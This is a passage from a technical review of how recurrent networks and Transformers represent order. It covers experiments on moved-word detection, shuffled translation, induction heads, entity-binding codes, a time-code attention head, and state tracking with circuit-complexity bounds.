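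### How strong the evidence is

The attention weights are correlational evidence. They show which token the query attends to, but a model can attend to a token without using everything in that token's state. Activation patching would be a more direct test. An experimenter could copy B's state from a sequence where A came earlier into a sequence without A, and see whether the answer changes to yes. Sorodoc and colleagues did not run this experiment.

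The accuracy of the variant without positional encoding is better evidence for part of the mechanism. In that variant, the causal mask is the only source of order information, and decoder attention can't detect order unless self-attention has already made each token's state depend on earlier tokens. The variant scored 92.1%, above the 75% limit for an order-blind model, so it must have used information about earlier tokens carried in the states of later ones. It remains uncertain whether the model uses this information exactly as the proposed steps describe.

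The results also come from one-layer models on random vectors, and larger models might behave differently. Sorodoc and colleagues published their code and data sets as *DiscreteSeq*, with an option to switch each component on or off, so the work should be easy to replicate, but there doesn't seem to be a published replication. Other researchers have compared how the two architectures handle order on different tasks, mostly using natural language.

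### Finding a moved word

Some early comparisons favoured LSTMs. In 2018, Tran and colleagues tested whether models choose the right verb form when a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". LSTMs did slightly but consistently better than Transformers, and their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb. LSTMs also did better on logical formulas longer than those in training. These tasks depend on both word order and sentence structure, so they don't test either alone.

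Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Ability of Self-Attention Networks to Learn Word Order*, designed a more specific test, word reordering detection. They took an English sentence, moved one random word to another place, and trained a model to find both where the word now stood and where it had come from. They compared three encoders, each with six layers of 512 units:

- **GRU.** It reads the sentence in both directions.
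- **Self-attention.** Every word can attend to every other, and the model has positional encodings.
- **Directional self-attention.** This also has positional encodings, but masks let a word attend only to earlier words or only to later ones, and the model uses both directions.

Yang and colleagues trained each encoder in two ways. In the first, they trained the whole network to find moved words, using seven million examples. In the second, they trained the encoder to translate English into German or Japanese, then froze it and trained only a small output layer to find moved words. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which the model found both the moved word's original position and its new one.

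| Encoder | Trained to find moved words | Trained to translate into German | Trained to translate into Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 68.2 | 33.9 | 29.0 |
| Self-attention | 60.1 | 41.6 | 32.8 |
| Directional self-attention | 68.0 | 39.7 | 31.2 |
| Self-attention, no positional encoding | 0.3 | 0.3 | Not tested |
| Directional, no positional encoding | 62.8 | 40.1 | 31.0 |

When the models were trained to find moved words, the GRU beat ordinary self-attention by eight points. When they were trained on translation instead, self-attention led by almost eight points for German and four for Japanese. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training objective can matter more than the architecture. A model keeps the order information that is useful for its training task.

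The last two rows fit the results on ordered feature detection. Without masks or positional encodings, self-attention almost never found the moved word. It scored 62.8% with masks alone, slightly more than the 60.1% with positional encodings alone.

The scores after translation training come from a probe, so they don't show that the translation system uses the order information. Encoders that kept more order information didn't always translate better. Directional self-attention kept less than ordinary self-attention but translated slightly better (27.6 BLEU for German, compared with 27.3). The encoders trained on translation were worse at finding words that had moved a long way, while those trained directly on the detection task did almost equally well at all distances. Yang and colleagues suggest that translation depends more on local patterns such as phrases.

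The task also measures more than order, because a model can detect a misplaced word only if it has learned what normal English looks like. The recurrent model is a GRU, so the results may not apply to LSTMs.

*How Does Selective Mechanism Improve Self-Attention Networks?* (2020) reports another experiment on the same task. Moved words were on average 8.7 words from their original place, but the standard self-attention model attended mostly to nearby words. A version that selects which words to attend to gave more weight to distant words and was more accurate, so some of the standard model's weakness came from how it had learned to distribute its attention.

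### Translating text with shuffled words

Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, asked how much translation quality drops when the source language has no fixed word order. They rewrote the English half of 1.9 million English–French sentence pairs in several ways and trained a new system on each version. They used two architectures, a three-layer bidirectional LSTM with attention and a six-layer Transformer.

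The most extreme version shuffled all the words of every English sentence, in both training and testing. The LSTM's BLEU score dropped to 18.5, from an average of 37.9 for versions with a fixed order of subject, verb and object. The Transformer's dropped from 37.8 to 25.8.

Because the shuffled text contains no order information, the experiment measures how well a system can turn an unordered collection of English words into a French sentence. The Transformer did this better, possibly because it can combine words directly, while an LSTM has to carry them through a state updated by random neighbours. The result is therefore not evidence that LSTMs depend more on order or represent it better.

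For a better test of order in the same study, Bisazza and colleagues wrote 7,200 short sentences in which subject and object can trade places, such as "the president thanks the minister" and "the minister thanks the president". They scored the translations with RIBES, which compares word order with that of a reference translation and has a maximum of 100. The table gives the scores.

| English source | LSTM | Transformer |
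|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (average of four orders) | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| Random order of subject, verb and object | 75.1 | 74.1 |
| Random order, with endings that fully mark the roles | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Random order, with endings that mark only number | 75.4 | 84.4 |

Both architectures were nearly perfect when order identified the subject. When the order was random and nothing else marked the roles, both did much worse, which confirms that the high scores in the first row depend on order and not on guesses from word meanings. With enough training data, an LSTM with attention learned who did what to whom from word order as well as a Transformer did. The two differed only in the last row, where number endings give a partial clue to the roles and the LSTM made little use of it.

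Most of this would not have shown up in tests on ordinary sentences. On text from the European Parliament, randomizing the order of subject, verb and object lowered the LSTM's score by only 0.8 BLEU points and the Transformer's by 0.3, because the roles are usually clear from the words themselves.

### Word lists in trained language models

Later work tested order detection in models trained only to predict the next word. In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) gave such models a short story in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. The second list contained the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns in a different order, or new nouns.

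The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. If the model retains the nouns, their surprisal should be lower in the second list than in the first. If it also retains their order, surprisal should be lower still when the second list keeps that order. The table gives the second list's surprisal as a percentage of the first's, for lists of ten unrelated nouns.

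| Model | Same order | Different order | New nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| 12-layer Transformer trained on Wikipedia text | 88% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-2 predicted the repeated list almost perfectly, and changing the order made its predictions far less certain. A Transformer with a similar design, trained on a much smaller amount of text from Wikipedia, showed the same pattern weakly.

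The LSTM had three layers and 182 million weights, more than either Transformer, and was trained on the same Wikipedia collection. With 26 tokens between the lists, surprisal fell by about 5%, and only if the nouns belonged to one category, such as birds. With four tokens between them, it fell by 5% for three unrelated nouns and 12% for three related ones. The reduction was about the same whether or not the nouns kept their order. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM remembered the general topic of the list rather than the sequence of words.

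The fairest comparison is with the Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and the gap there is small, since that model's preference for the original order was only four percentage points. GPT-2's much stronger memory for order is partly due to its larger training set. The LSTM result agrees with Khandelwal and colleagues' finding that shuffling words more than 50 tokens back made no difference to an LSTM's predictions. The GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat random sequences did store order, so a recurrent network can learn to do this if its training rewards it, but predicting ordinary text may not reward it enough.

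Armeni and colleagues also intervened on GPT-2. They shuffled the rows of the matrices that produce queries and keys in all 12 layers, which destroys the learned attention patterns. For ten related nouns, the surprisal of the repeated list rose from 3% to 90% of the first list's. The model still retained some memory of the nouns, but surprisal was no longer lower when they were repeated in their original order than in a different one. This is causal evidence that memory for order depends on learned attention. However, the shuffling also disrupts everything else that attention does, and it doesn't identify which heads matter.

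Order sensitivity also required a larger model. Transformers with 1 and 3 layers, trained on the same Wikipedia text, showed some memory for the nouns but none for their order. Memory for order appeared gradually in models with 6 and 12 layers. Two layers can be enough to detect order in principle, so these results reflect what models learn from ordinary text rather than what they could represent. The deeper models also had more weights, and Armeni and colleagues could not separate the effect of depth from that of the number of weights.

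### Larger tests on formal languages

Formal languages allow a much larger version of the ordered detection test. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, and the network has to decide whether a string belongs to the set. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 1,800 such languages. In 90 of them, a string must contain certain symbols in a certain order, with any number of other symbols between them. The simplest such rule is "an a somewhere before a b".

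They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and two-layer Transformers on each language, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings of 20 to 29 symbols. Unlike Sorodoc and colleagues, they selected the training settings separately for each architecture. They tested each network on strings of the same length and on longer ones of up to 50 symbols. For each length range, they used random strings and pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, where only one string in the pair belongs to the language.

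The networks generally did worse on the pairs, often by a wide margin. Random strings can make a network look better than it is because clues other than order may reveal the answer. For example, in a random 25-letter string of a's, b's, c's and d's that has an a somewhere before a b, about half the letters are a's and b's. In a random string without one, every b must come before every a, and such strings have fewer of both letters. A network that ignored order and only counted a's and b's would be right about three times in four.

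The networks also generally did worse on rules about which symbols come before others than on rules about which symbols are adjacent. The earlier result for masked Transformers without positional encodings was the opposite, with precedence easier than adjacency. Which kind of order is easier for a network therefore seems to depend on its design and on how it gets information about position.

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) compares simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and Transformers on a wide range of formal languages common in earlier research. The recurrent networks often did better, in contrast to the 2021 results on feature detection. Many of these languages require more than detecting which of two symbols came first. According to the paper, it is still an open question why Transformers nevertheless do so much better on natural language.

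## How language models carry earlier tokens into later states

In the one-layer model that Sorodoc and colleagues trained to detect ordered features, self-attention copied the earlier feature into the later token's state. Researchers have since found three ways that full-size language models do something similar. Induction heads find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Order codes number the people and objects in a text in the order they are introduced. A time code marks how far into a long text a passage appeared.

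Experiments on such mechanisms can support three different claims:

- **Present.** A later state contains information about earlier tokens. A probe, or a visible pattern in the states, is enough to show this.
- **Used.** The model's answer depends on that information. Changing the information changes the answer in the way the proposed mechanism predicts.
- **Needed.** The model does worse without the information, and removing something comparable does less harm.

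A model can use information without needing it, because it may have a second way to reach the same answer.

### Induction heads

Suppose that A B occurs somewhere in a text and that A then occurs again. B is a reasonable guess for the next token. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about A to B's state.
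2. B's state now holds two things, its own identity and "preceded by A".
3. When A occurs again, an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches the key of any state marked "preceded by A". It therefore attends to B.
4. The induction head copies B's identity into the state of the second A, which makes B more likely as the next token.

If the text had begun with B A instead, B's state would not contain "preceded by A", and the induction head would attend to the token that followed A. The mechanism therefore depends on which tokens are adjacent.

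Researchers at Anthropic found induction heads in 2021, in two-layer models that had attention but no feedforward networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) gave a definition that also works for large models. Under this definition, when a random sequence appears twice, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier copy and raises its probability as the next token.

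They also tested why the mechanism normally takes two layers. In a modified model, each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a learned number for each head. The change gives every key the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With it, one-layer models showed a sharp improvement in their use of context, which never happens in ordinary one-layer models. Deeper models improved earlier in training than they did without it.

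Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from small models without feedforward networks eliminated almost all of the models' in-context learning, meaning the use of earlier text to improve later predictions. They measured in-context learning by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but for large models they had only correlational evidence, mainly that induction heads appear in training at the same time as in-context learning improves.

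### What later studies changed

Later work has narrowed that claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task demonstrated in a prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. They removed heads of each kind from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

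Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap little, but function-vector heads also tend to score fairly high as induction heads. Removing the top induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt also tested removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy much more.

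Olsson and colleagues' earlier measure gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of earlier text more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three other models.

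Yin and Steinhardt also tracked attention heads during training. Many heads began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Few-shot tasks such as finding opposites hardly depend on the order of the examples, so these results leave open whether induction heads matter for recalling a sequence in order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested this in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. To rank the heads, they showed each model a sequence of N = 1,000 tokens twice and calculated an induction score:

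I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a_{i,j} is the attention from position i to position j. With the five-token sequence ABCDE repeated, the second A stands at position 6, and the score counts its attention to position 2, the first B.

They then gave each model a prompt with ten lists of 14 letters. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to reproduce the tenth. The table shows how often the model followed a letter it produced with the next letter in the list.

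| Model | No heads removed | 50 induction heads | 50 random heads | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads impaired ordered recall more than removing 50 random heads in all four models, so these models need induction heads for the task. Removing 100 random heads also severely impaired recall, and one model did worse after losing random heads than after losing induction heads. Mistral and Gemma models did not learn the task reliably, so the result covers only two model families.

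In a second test, with no examples in the prompt, Bajaj and colleagues gave the models 500 random words, repeated one from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model this was about 4%. It fell to 1.4% without 100 induction heads and rose to 6.9% without 100 random heads. Llama showed almost no preference for the word that had originally followed, although it could reproduce lists nearly perfectly when the prompt contained examples. So how strongly a model follows the original order depends on the prompt as well as on its heads.

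The induction heads responsible are spread through the network. Removing heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from all layers. Bajaj and colleagues mostly removed heads by zeroing their attention, which can exaggerate a head's importance. When they instead replaced the attention with a uniform average, the effect was similar but smaller.

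*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger result on artificial token sequences. With all induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

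Models have another way to copy ordinary text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which attend to the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the end of the next word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", tokenized as "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head attends to "ane", where the state represents the whole word.

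They identified the token heads and concept heads by activation patching. They copied a head's output from a run on a repeated sequence into a run without the repetition, and measured whether the next token, or the one after it, became more likely. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token heads stopped the model from copying lists of random tokens but did not affect its copying of English words. Removing the concept heads impaired translation but did not affect literal copying. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9B, were less clear.

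With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it would normally have copied. It changed "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" to "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light", which kept the meaning but changed the order. Token induction heads are therefore needed to reproduce the exact order of words when meaning doesn't determine it.

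In the large models, these experiments removed or patched the heads that read the earlier information, but none edited the "preceded by A" part of B's state. The evidence that the heads match on this information is strongest in small models, where the modified keys supplied it directly.

### Codes for the order of introduction

An induction head relies on a token following the same neighbour as before. But a question such as "What is in Box M?" may come long after the sentence about Box M and use different wording. To answer it, a model has to connect each box with its contents, which researchers call binding.

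*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) describes vectors that mark which entity belongs with which attribute. The vectors lie in a continuous space, and the model can distinguish them only when they are far enough apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that this kind of marking encodes the order in which the text introduced the entities. In a typical text, Box Z held coffee, Box M a stone and Box H a map, and the model had to complete a final sentence about what Box Z held.

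The proposed mechanism has these parts:

1. **Writing.** As the model processes the text, the state of each box's letter comes to contain the box's number in the order of introduction: 0 for Z, 1 for M and 2 for H.
2. **Storage.** In the middle layers, this number corresponds to a position along one direction in the space of states. Dai and colleagues found the direction with principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.
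3. **Reading.** The model picks out the object whose number matches that of the box. Dai and colleagues did not identify the heads that write and read the code.

To test whether the model uses the code, Dai and colleagues moved the state of the first box along this direction in equal steps. After one step, Llama-2-7B answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two, the map. In a text with seven boxes, one to six steps gave the answers stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. The correct sequence was stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, so the edit repeated the map and skipped the coat. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the code being continuous. Each number covers a range, so a fixed step can stay inside one range or jump past the next.

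Boxes introduced later normally have later positions in the text, so the direction could have encoded token position instead of order of introduction. Dai and colleagues built further data sets to separate the two, for example by adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, which shifts every position but leaves the order unchanged. They conclude that the code represents order of introduction. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related test that kept the introductions fixed and rearranged later mentions of the same entities. The code kept its structure, and editing it still changed the answers.

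These experiments show that models contain the order code and use it. Dai and colleagues shifted the code without removing it, so the experiments don't show whether a model could answer without it.

### Following an order code through the layers

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how such codes travel between tokens. Their stories have two characters who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, they found these stages:

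| Layers | Token | What its state holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers | Whether each came first or second |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The order codes of the drink's character and container, and the drink's own order code |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | The order code of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

The model copies the order codes of a character and a container to two places, the drink's token and the last token of the prompt. Attention at the last token can then match the two copies and retrieve the drink's order code. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this code to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. With an induction head, by contrast, the model copies the earlier token's information only to the next token, where attention from a later occurrence of the same token finds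 it.

One of their patching experiments distinguishes an order code from the answer itself. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so that the correct answer is "tea". They then copied the state of the last token from the second story into the first:

- If the state contains the answer, the model should now say "tea".
- If it contains "the first drink", the model should say "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories.

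Copying the state at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", while copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. So the model first identifies the drink by its order and only later retrieves the word.

This is strong evidence that the model uses order codes, because a nonspecific disturbance would probably not produce "beer" so consistently. But the experiments swapped the codes rather than deleting them, so they don't show that the model needs them. Prakash and colleagues also used only stories that the model had answered correctly, with two items of each kind. Each lookback retrieves information that an earlier state already holds, which isn't enough to handle a series of swaps because no single token contains the result.

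### Retrieval by position or by content

Codes that work for two drinks may not work for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item:

- **Positional.** The model retrieves the item from, say, the second clause.
- **Lexical.** It retrieves the item that belongs with the name in the question.
- **Reflexive.** It follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

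To tell the methods apart, they wrote pairs of texts for which each method would give a different answer after patching. The patch copies the last token's state from a run on the right-hand text, where the question is what Ann loves, into a run on the left-hand text, where the question is what Tim loves.

| Clause | Text that receives the state | Text that supplies the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
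| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

If the copied state means "second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it means "what belongs with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the model would answer "tea".

In a list of 20 clauses, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for clauses at the beginning and end. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers. Many of the other answers were items from nearby clauses, so the model still had positional information, but it was imprecise.

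The choice between the other two methods, lexical and reflexive, depends on the causal mask. After "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can contain information about Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" lexically. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", but the state at "Tim" can't contain information about the later word "tea", so in such cases the models relied on the reflexive pointer.

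Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's answers. The score of the item in clause i is

Y_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the three methods select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, whose width σ depends on the clause, and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula matched the model's answers with a similarity of 0.95. A rule that always picked the clause at i_P scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely.

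That gap comes mainly from the simple rule's assumption that position is exact, not from leaving out the two content-based methods. Even without those methods, a version with only the bell curve scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which word in the clause was the answer.

Adding filler sentences weakened positional retrieval further. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma-2-2B had almost no positional information about clauses in the first half of the text, except the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

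The patching results show that models use all three kinds of information, and the pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Comparing the formulas doesn't show which kinds are needed, because dropping a term from the formula doesn't remove anything from the language model.

In all of these binding tasks, moving a whole clause doesn't change the correct answer. For example, Ann loves ale whether the text mentions her first or last. The model still uses order as a label to tell the clauses apart.

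### Judging which passage came first

In the sequence order recall task, a person or model reads a long text, then sees two passages from it and says which came first. *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task with 36,000 pairs of passages from nine books. Models were right up to 95% of the time when the prompt included a 250-word excerpt containing both passages, but accuracy fell quickly with longer excerpts. Training a model further on the books, without including the text in the prompt, did not significantly improve accuracy, so the models could recall order only when the text was in the prompt.

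In a later study, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B all of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, followed by a pair of 50-word passages. They presented each pair in both orders so that a preference for the answer "A" or "B" could not affect the score.

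For comparison, 97 people who had finished the book within the previous 30 days each judged about ten pairs of passages from memory. They were near chance for passages close together and did better as the distance grew. Both models showed the same pattern, reaching at least 70% for passages far apart. On the 296 pairs used in the comparison, the 8B model's accuracy did not differ significantly from the readers' at any distance. The 70B model did better than the readers for passages 16,000 to 24,000 words apart. The similar pattern of errors doesn't mean that people and models use the same mechanism, since the models had the full text available and the readers did not.

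Pink and colleagues tested whether the models solve the task by reasoning about the plot, for example that a murder comes before its investigation. They cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks, which destroys the story but keeps the wording of each block. Across four shuffled versions, neither model's accuracy changed significantly, and both still did better when the passages were farther apart. This suggests that the models don't need the plot to judge order. It also makes it unlikely that the models had learned the answers from copies of the book in their training data.

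### A time code and the head that retrieves it

Pink and colleagues then searched each attention head for information about when a passage had appeared. For every passage, they averaged two sets of vectors: the head's value vectors from the passage's original place in the text, and the head's outputs when the passage appeared again in the question.

To find a direction that tracks time rather than content, the study used a text of 60,000 random English nouns. It took the direction along which the vectors for the text's passages varied most, then tested that direction on the shuffled novels and a transcript of the British House of Commons. If a head has a general time code, sorting passages by their position along this direction should put them in the right order. The study looked for heads where the same direction worked for both the original passages and the repeated ones.

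In each model, one head stood out by a wide margin. It was head 11 in layer 8 of the 8B model and head 21 in layer 14 of the 70B model. The mechanism they propose has four steps:

1. While the model processes the novel, the head's value vectors take on a component that changes steadily from the beginning of the text to the end.
2. The model stores these vectors in its key-value cache.
3. When a passage appears again in the question, the head attends to the original and copies its value vectors, including the time component, into the states of the repeated passage.
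4. Later layers use the two time components to decide which passage came first.

The attention weights are consistent with the third step. For tokens in a repeated passage, the head placed an average of 64% of its attention on the original passage in the 8B model and 39% in the 70B model. Pink and colleagues did not trace the comparison in the fourth step.

They tested the code by changing the head's output o along the time direction w, a vector of length 1:

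õ = o + (α − 1)(o · w) w

Setting α to 0 removes the time component and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Setting α above 1 strengthens the component. For example, if w = (1, 0) and o = (3, 4), α = 0 gives (0, 4) and α = 1.75 gives (5.25, 4). The researchers made the change only at the tokens of the two repeated passages, so it could not affect how the model had processed the novel.

Removing the time component lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% in both models, leaving their average performance near chance. When the test was repeated for every head in the 8B model, this head was the only one the model needed for high accuracy. In the 70B model, the test covered 180 heads, and removing the time component from some of the others improved accuracy. Strengthening the component by a factor of 1.75 raised the 8B model's accuracy by up to 9%.

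The study therefore supports all three claims. The states of the repeated passages contain time information, since one fixed direction puts passages from unrelated texts in order. The models use this information, because strengthening it improves their judgments. They also depend on it for this task at this length, since removing one direction from one head eliminates most of their advantage over guessing.

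The need depends on the length of the text. In a small follow-up experiment, the 8B model had to order four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's order and the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Text in the prompt | Full model | Time head removed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 25,000 words | 0.31 | 0.11 |

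On the short text, the model kept most of its ability without the head, so it must have had other ways to recover order. Using texts of about 8,000 tokens, Pink and colleagues also found one head that stood out in each of two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing it lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral and from 65% to 60% in Qwen. They describe these results as preliminary.

### The time code without rotary encoding

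Llama models use rotary encoding, which could have been the source of the time code. Pink and colleagues switched rotary encoding off in the trained 8B model and repeated the analysis on sequences of random tokens. The code was still there, and it ordered passages more accurately than before. For these random sequences, its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the direction from the main experiments, whether rotary encoding was on or off. The change of text and prompt is therefore probably why the similarity was below 1.

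An untrained model with random weights had little of this time information, with or without rotary encoding, so the code is mostly learned. By contrast, the similarity between neighbouring states that Zuo and colleagues studied was strongest before training. The causal mask can still provide information about order when rotary encoding is off, but the experiment doesn't establish that the code comes from the mask.

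Switching off rotary encoding also disrupts a trained model's answers, so Pink and colleagues did not test whether the model could still judge order. They showed that the code is present without rotary encoding, but not that the model can still use it. The experiment also does not show that a model trained without rotary encoding would learn the same code.

Pink and colleagues tested only Transformers and leave open whether hybrid models have such a head. A purely recurrent network would need a different mechanism, since it keeps no separate value vectors for the original passage that a head could look up.

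## Tracking a state that every token can change

State tracking requires the model to compute the combined effect of a series of changes, whereas the mechanisms in the previous section retrieve information already stored in an earlier token's state.

### Three cups and two swaps

Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and only two moves are allowed. L swaps the left cup with the middle one, and R swaps the middle cup with the right one. As in the earlier example with three variables, the result depends on the order of the moves. L then R turns ABC into BCA, while R then L turns it into CAB. The table shows what each move does to every arrangement.

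| Arrangement | After L | After R |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | BAC | ACB |
| BAC | ABC | BCA |
| ACB | CAB | ABC |
| BCA | CBA | BAC |
| CAB | ACB | CBA |
| CBA | BCA | CAB |

Someone who follows the moves one at a time needs only this table and the current row. The answer to the word problem is a single operation. For LR it is "move the first cup to the end", for RL it is "move the last cup to the front", and for LL it is "do nothing". There are only six operations, however long the sequence gets. They must be combined in order but can be grouped in any way, so one can work out LRRL by combining LR and RL separately and then combining the two results, which cancel.

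Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a monoid, or a group if every operation can be undone by one in the set. The six rearrangements of three objects form the group S₃, and the 120 rearrangements of five objects form S₅.

### Four levels of update

The four kinds of program statement described earlier correspond to four levels of difficulty in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. The levels are based on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows how to build any finite system of updates as a cascade of simple parts. Each part receives the current token and the states of the parts before it. A problem's level depends on which parts it needs.

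| Level | Code | Algebraic name | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | r-trivial | Switches that turn on and stay on |
| Overwrite by value | `x = 2`, after an earlier `x = 4` | Aperiodic | Registers that keep the last value written |
| Self-referential update | `x = x + 5` | Soluble | Registers, and counters that wrap around at a prime number |
| Swap by reference | `x, y = y, x` | General finite | Also groups that don't break down into counters |

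In an r-trivial system, the running result can never return to an earlier value once it has changed. In an aperiodic system it can, but repeating the same update eventually stops having any effect. For example, writing 2 into x a second time changes nothing. A system that includes swaps or a counter that wraps around is not aperiodic, because repeating those updates keeps changing the result.

The levels don't rank tasks by how much order matters. The result of overwriting depends on order, yet overwriting belongs to the second level, while a program made only of increments belongs to the third even though it gives the same result in any order.

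The code is also only a guide, because swapping three cups is a third-level problem. We can get the answer by counting the Rs in even places, subtracting the Rs in odd places, and taking the remainder after dividing by 3. This is the number of times to move the first cup to the end. If the total number of moves is odd, we then apply one L. For LRL, the count is 1 and the number of moves is odd, so the cups go from ABC to BCA and then to CBA, which matches the table.

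*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes the general method for tracking three objects, which is to record whether the number of swaps is odd and count rotations modulo 3. Tracking four objects can also be reduced to counters, and five is the smallest number for which this is impossible.

### The argument from circuit depth

Complexity theorists classify problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether at least a set number of them are 1. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

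The case against Transformers runs as follows:

1. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that it falls within TC⁰ if each number has at most about log n bits for a text of n tokens.
2. The word problem for five objects is complete for NC¹. Any problem in NC¹ can be converted into it, so a TC⁰ solution to this one would put all of NC¹ in TC⁰.
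3. TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.
4. Therefore, no single Transformer solves the five-object problem at every length.

David Barrington proved the second step in 1986 by expressing logical operations as shuffles. Suppose someone makes move a only if statement p is true, and move b only if q is true, following the sequence a, b, undo a, undo b. If either statement is false, the moves cancel. If both are true and a and b don't commute, the order changes. With the cups, L and R each undo themselves, so the full sequence is LRLR. The cups end up in the order CAB if "p and q" is true, and in their original order if it is false.

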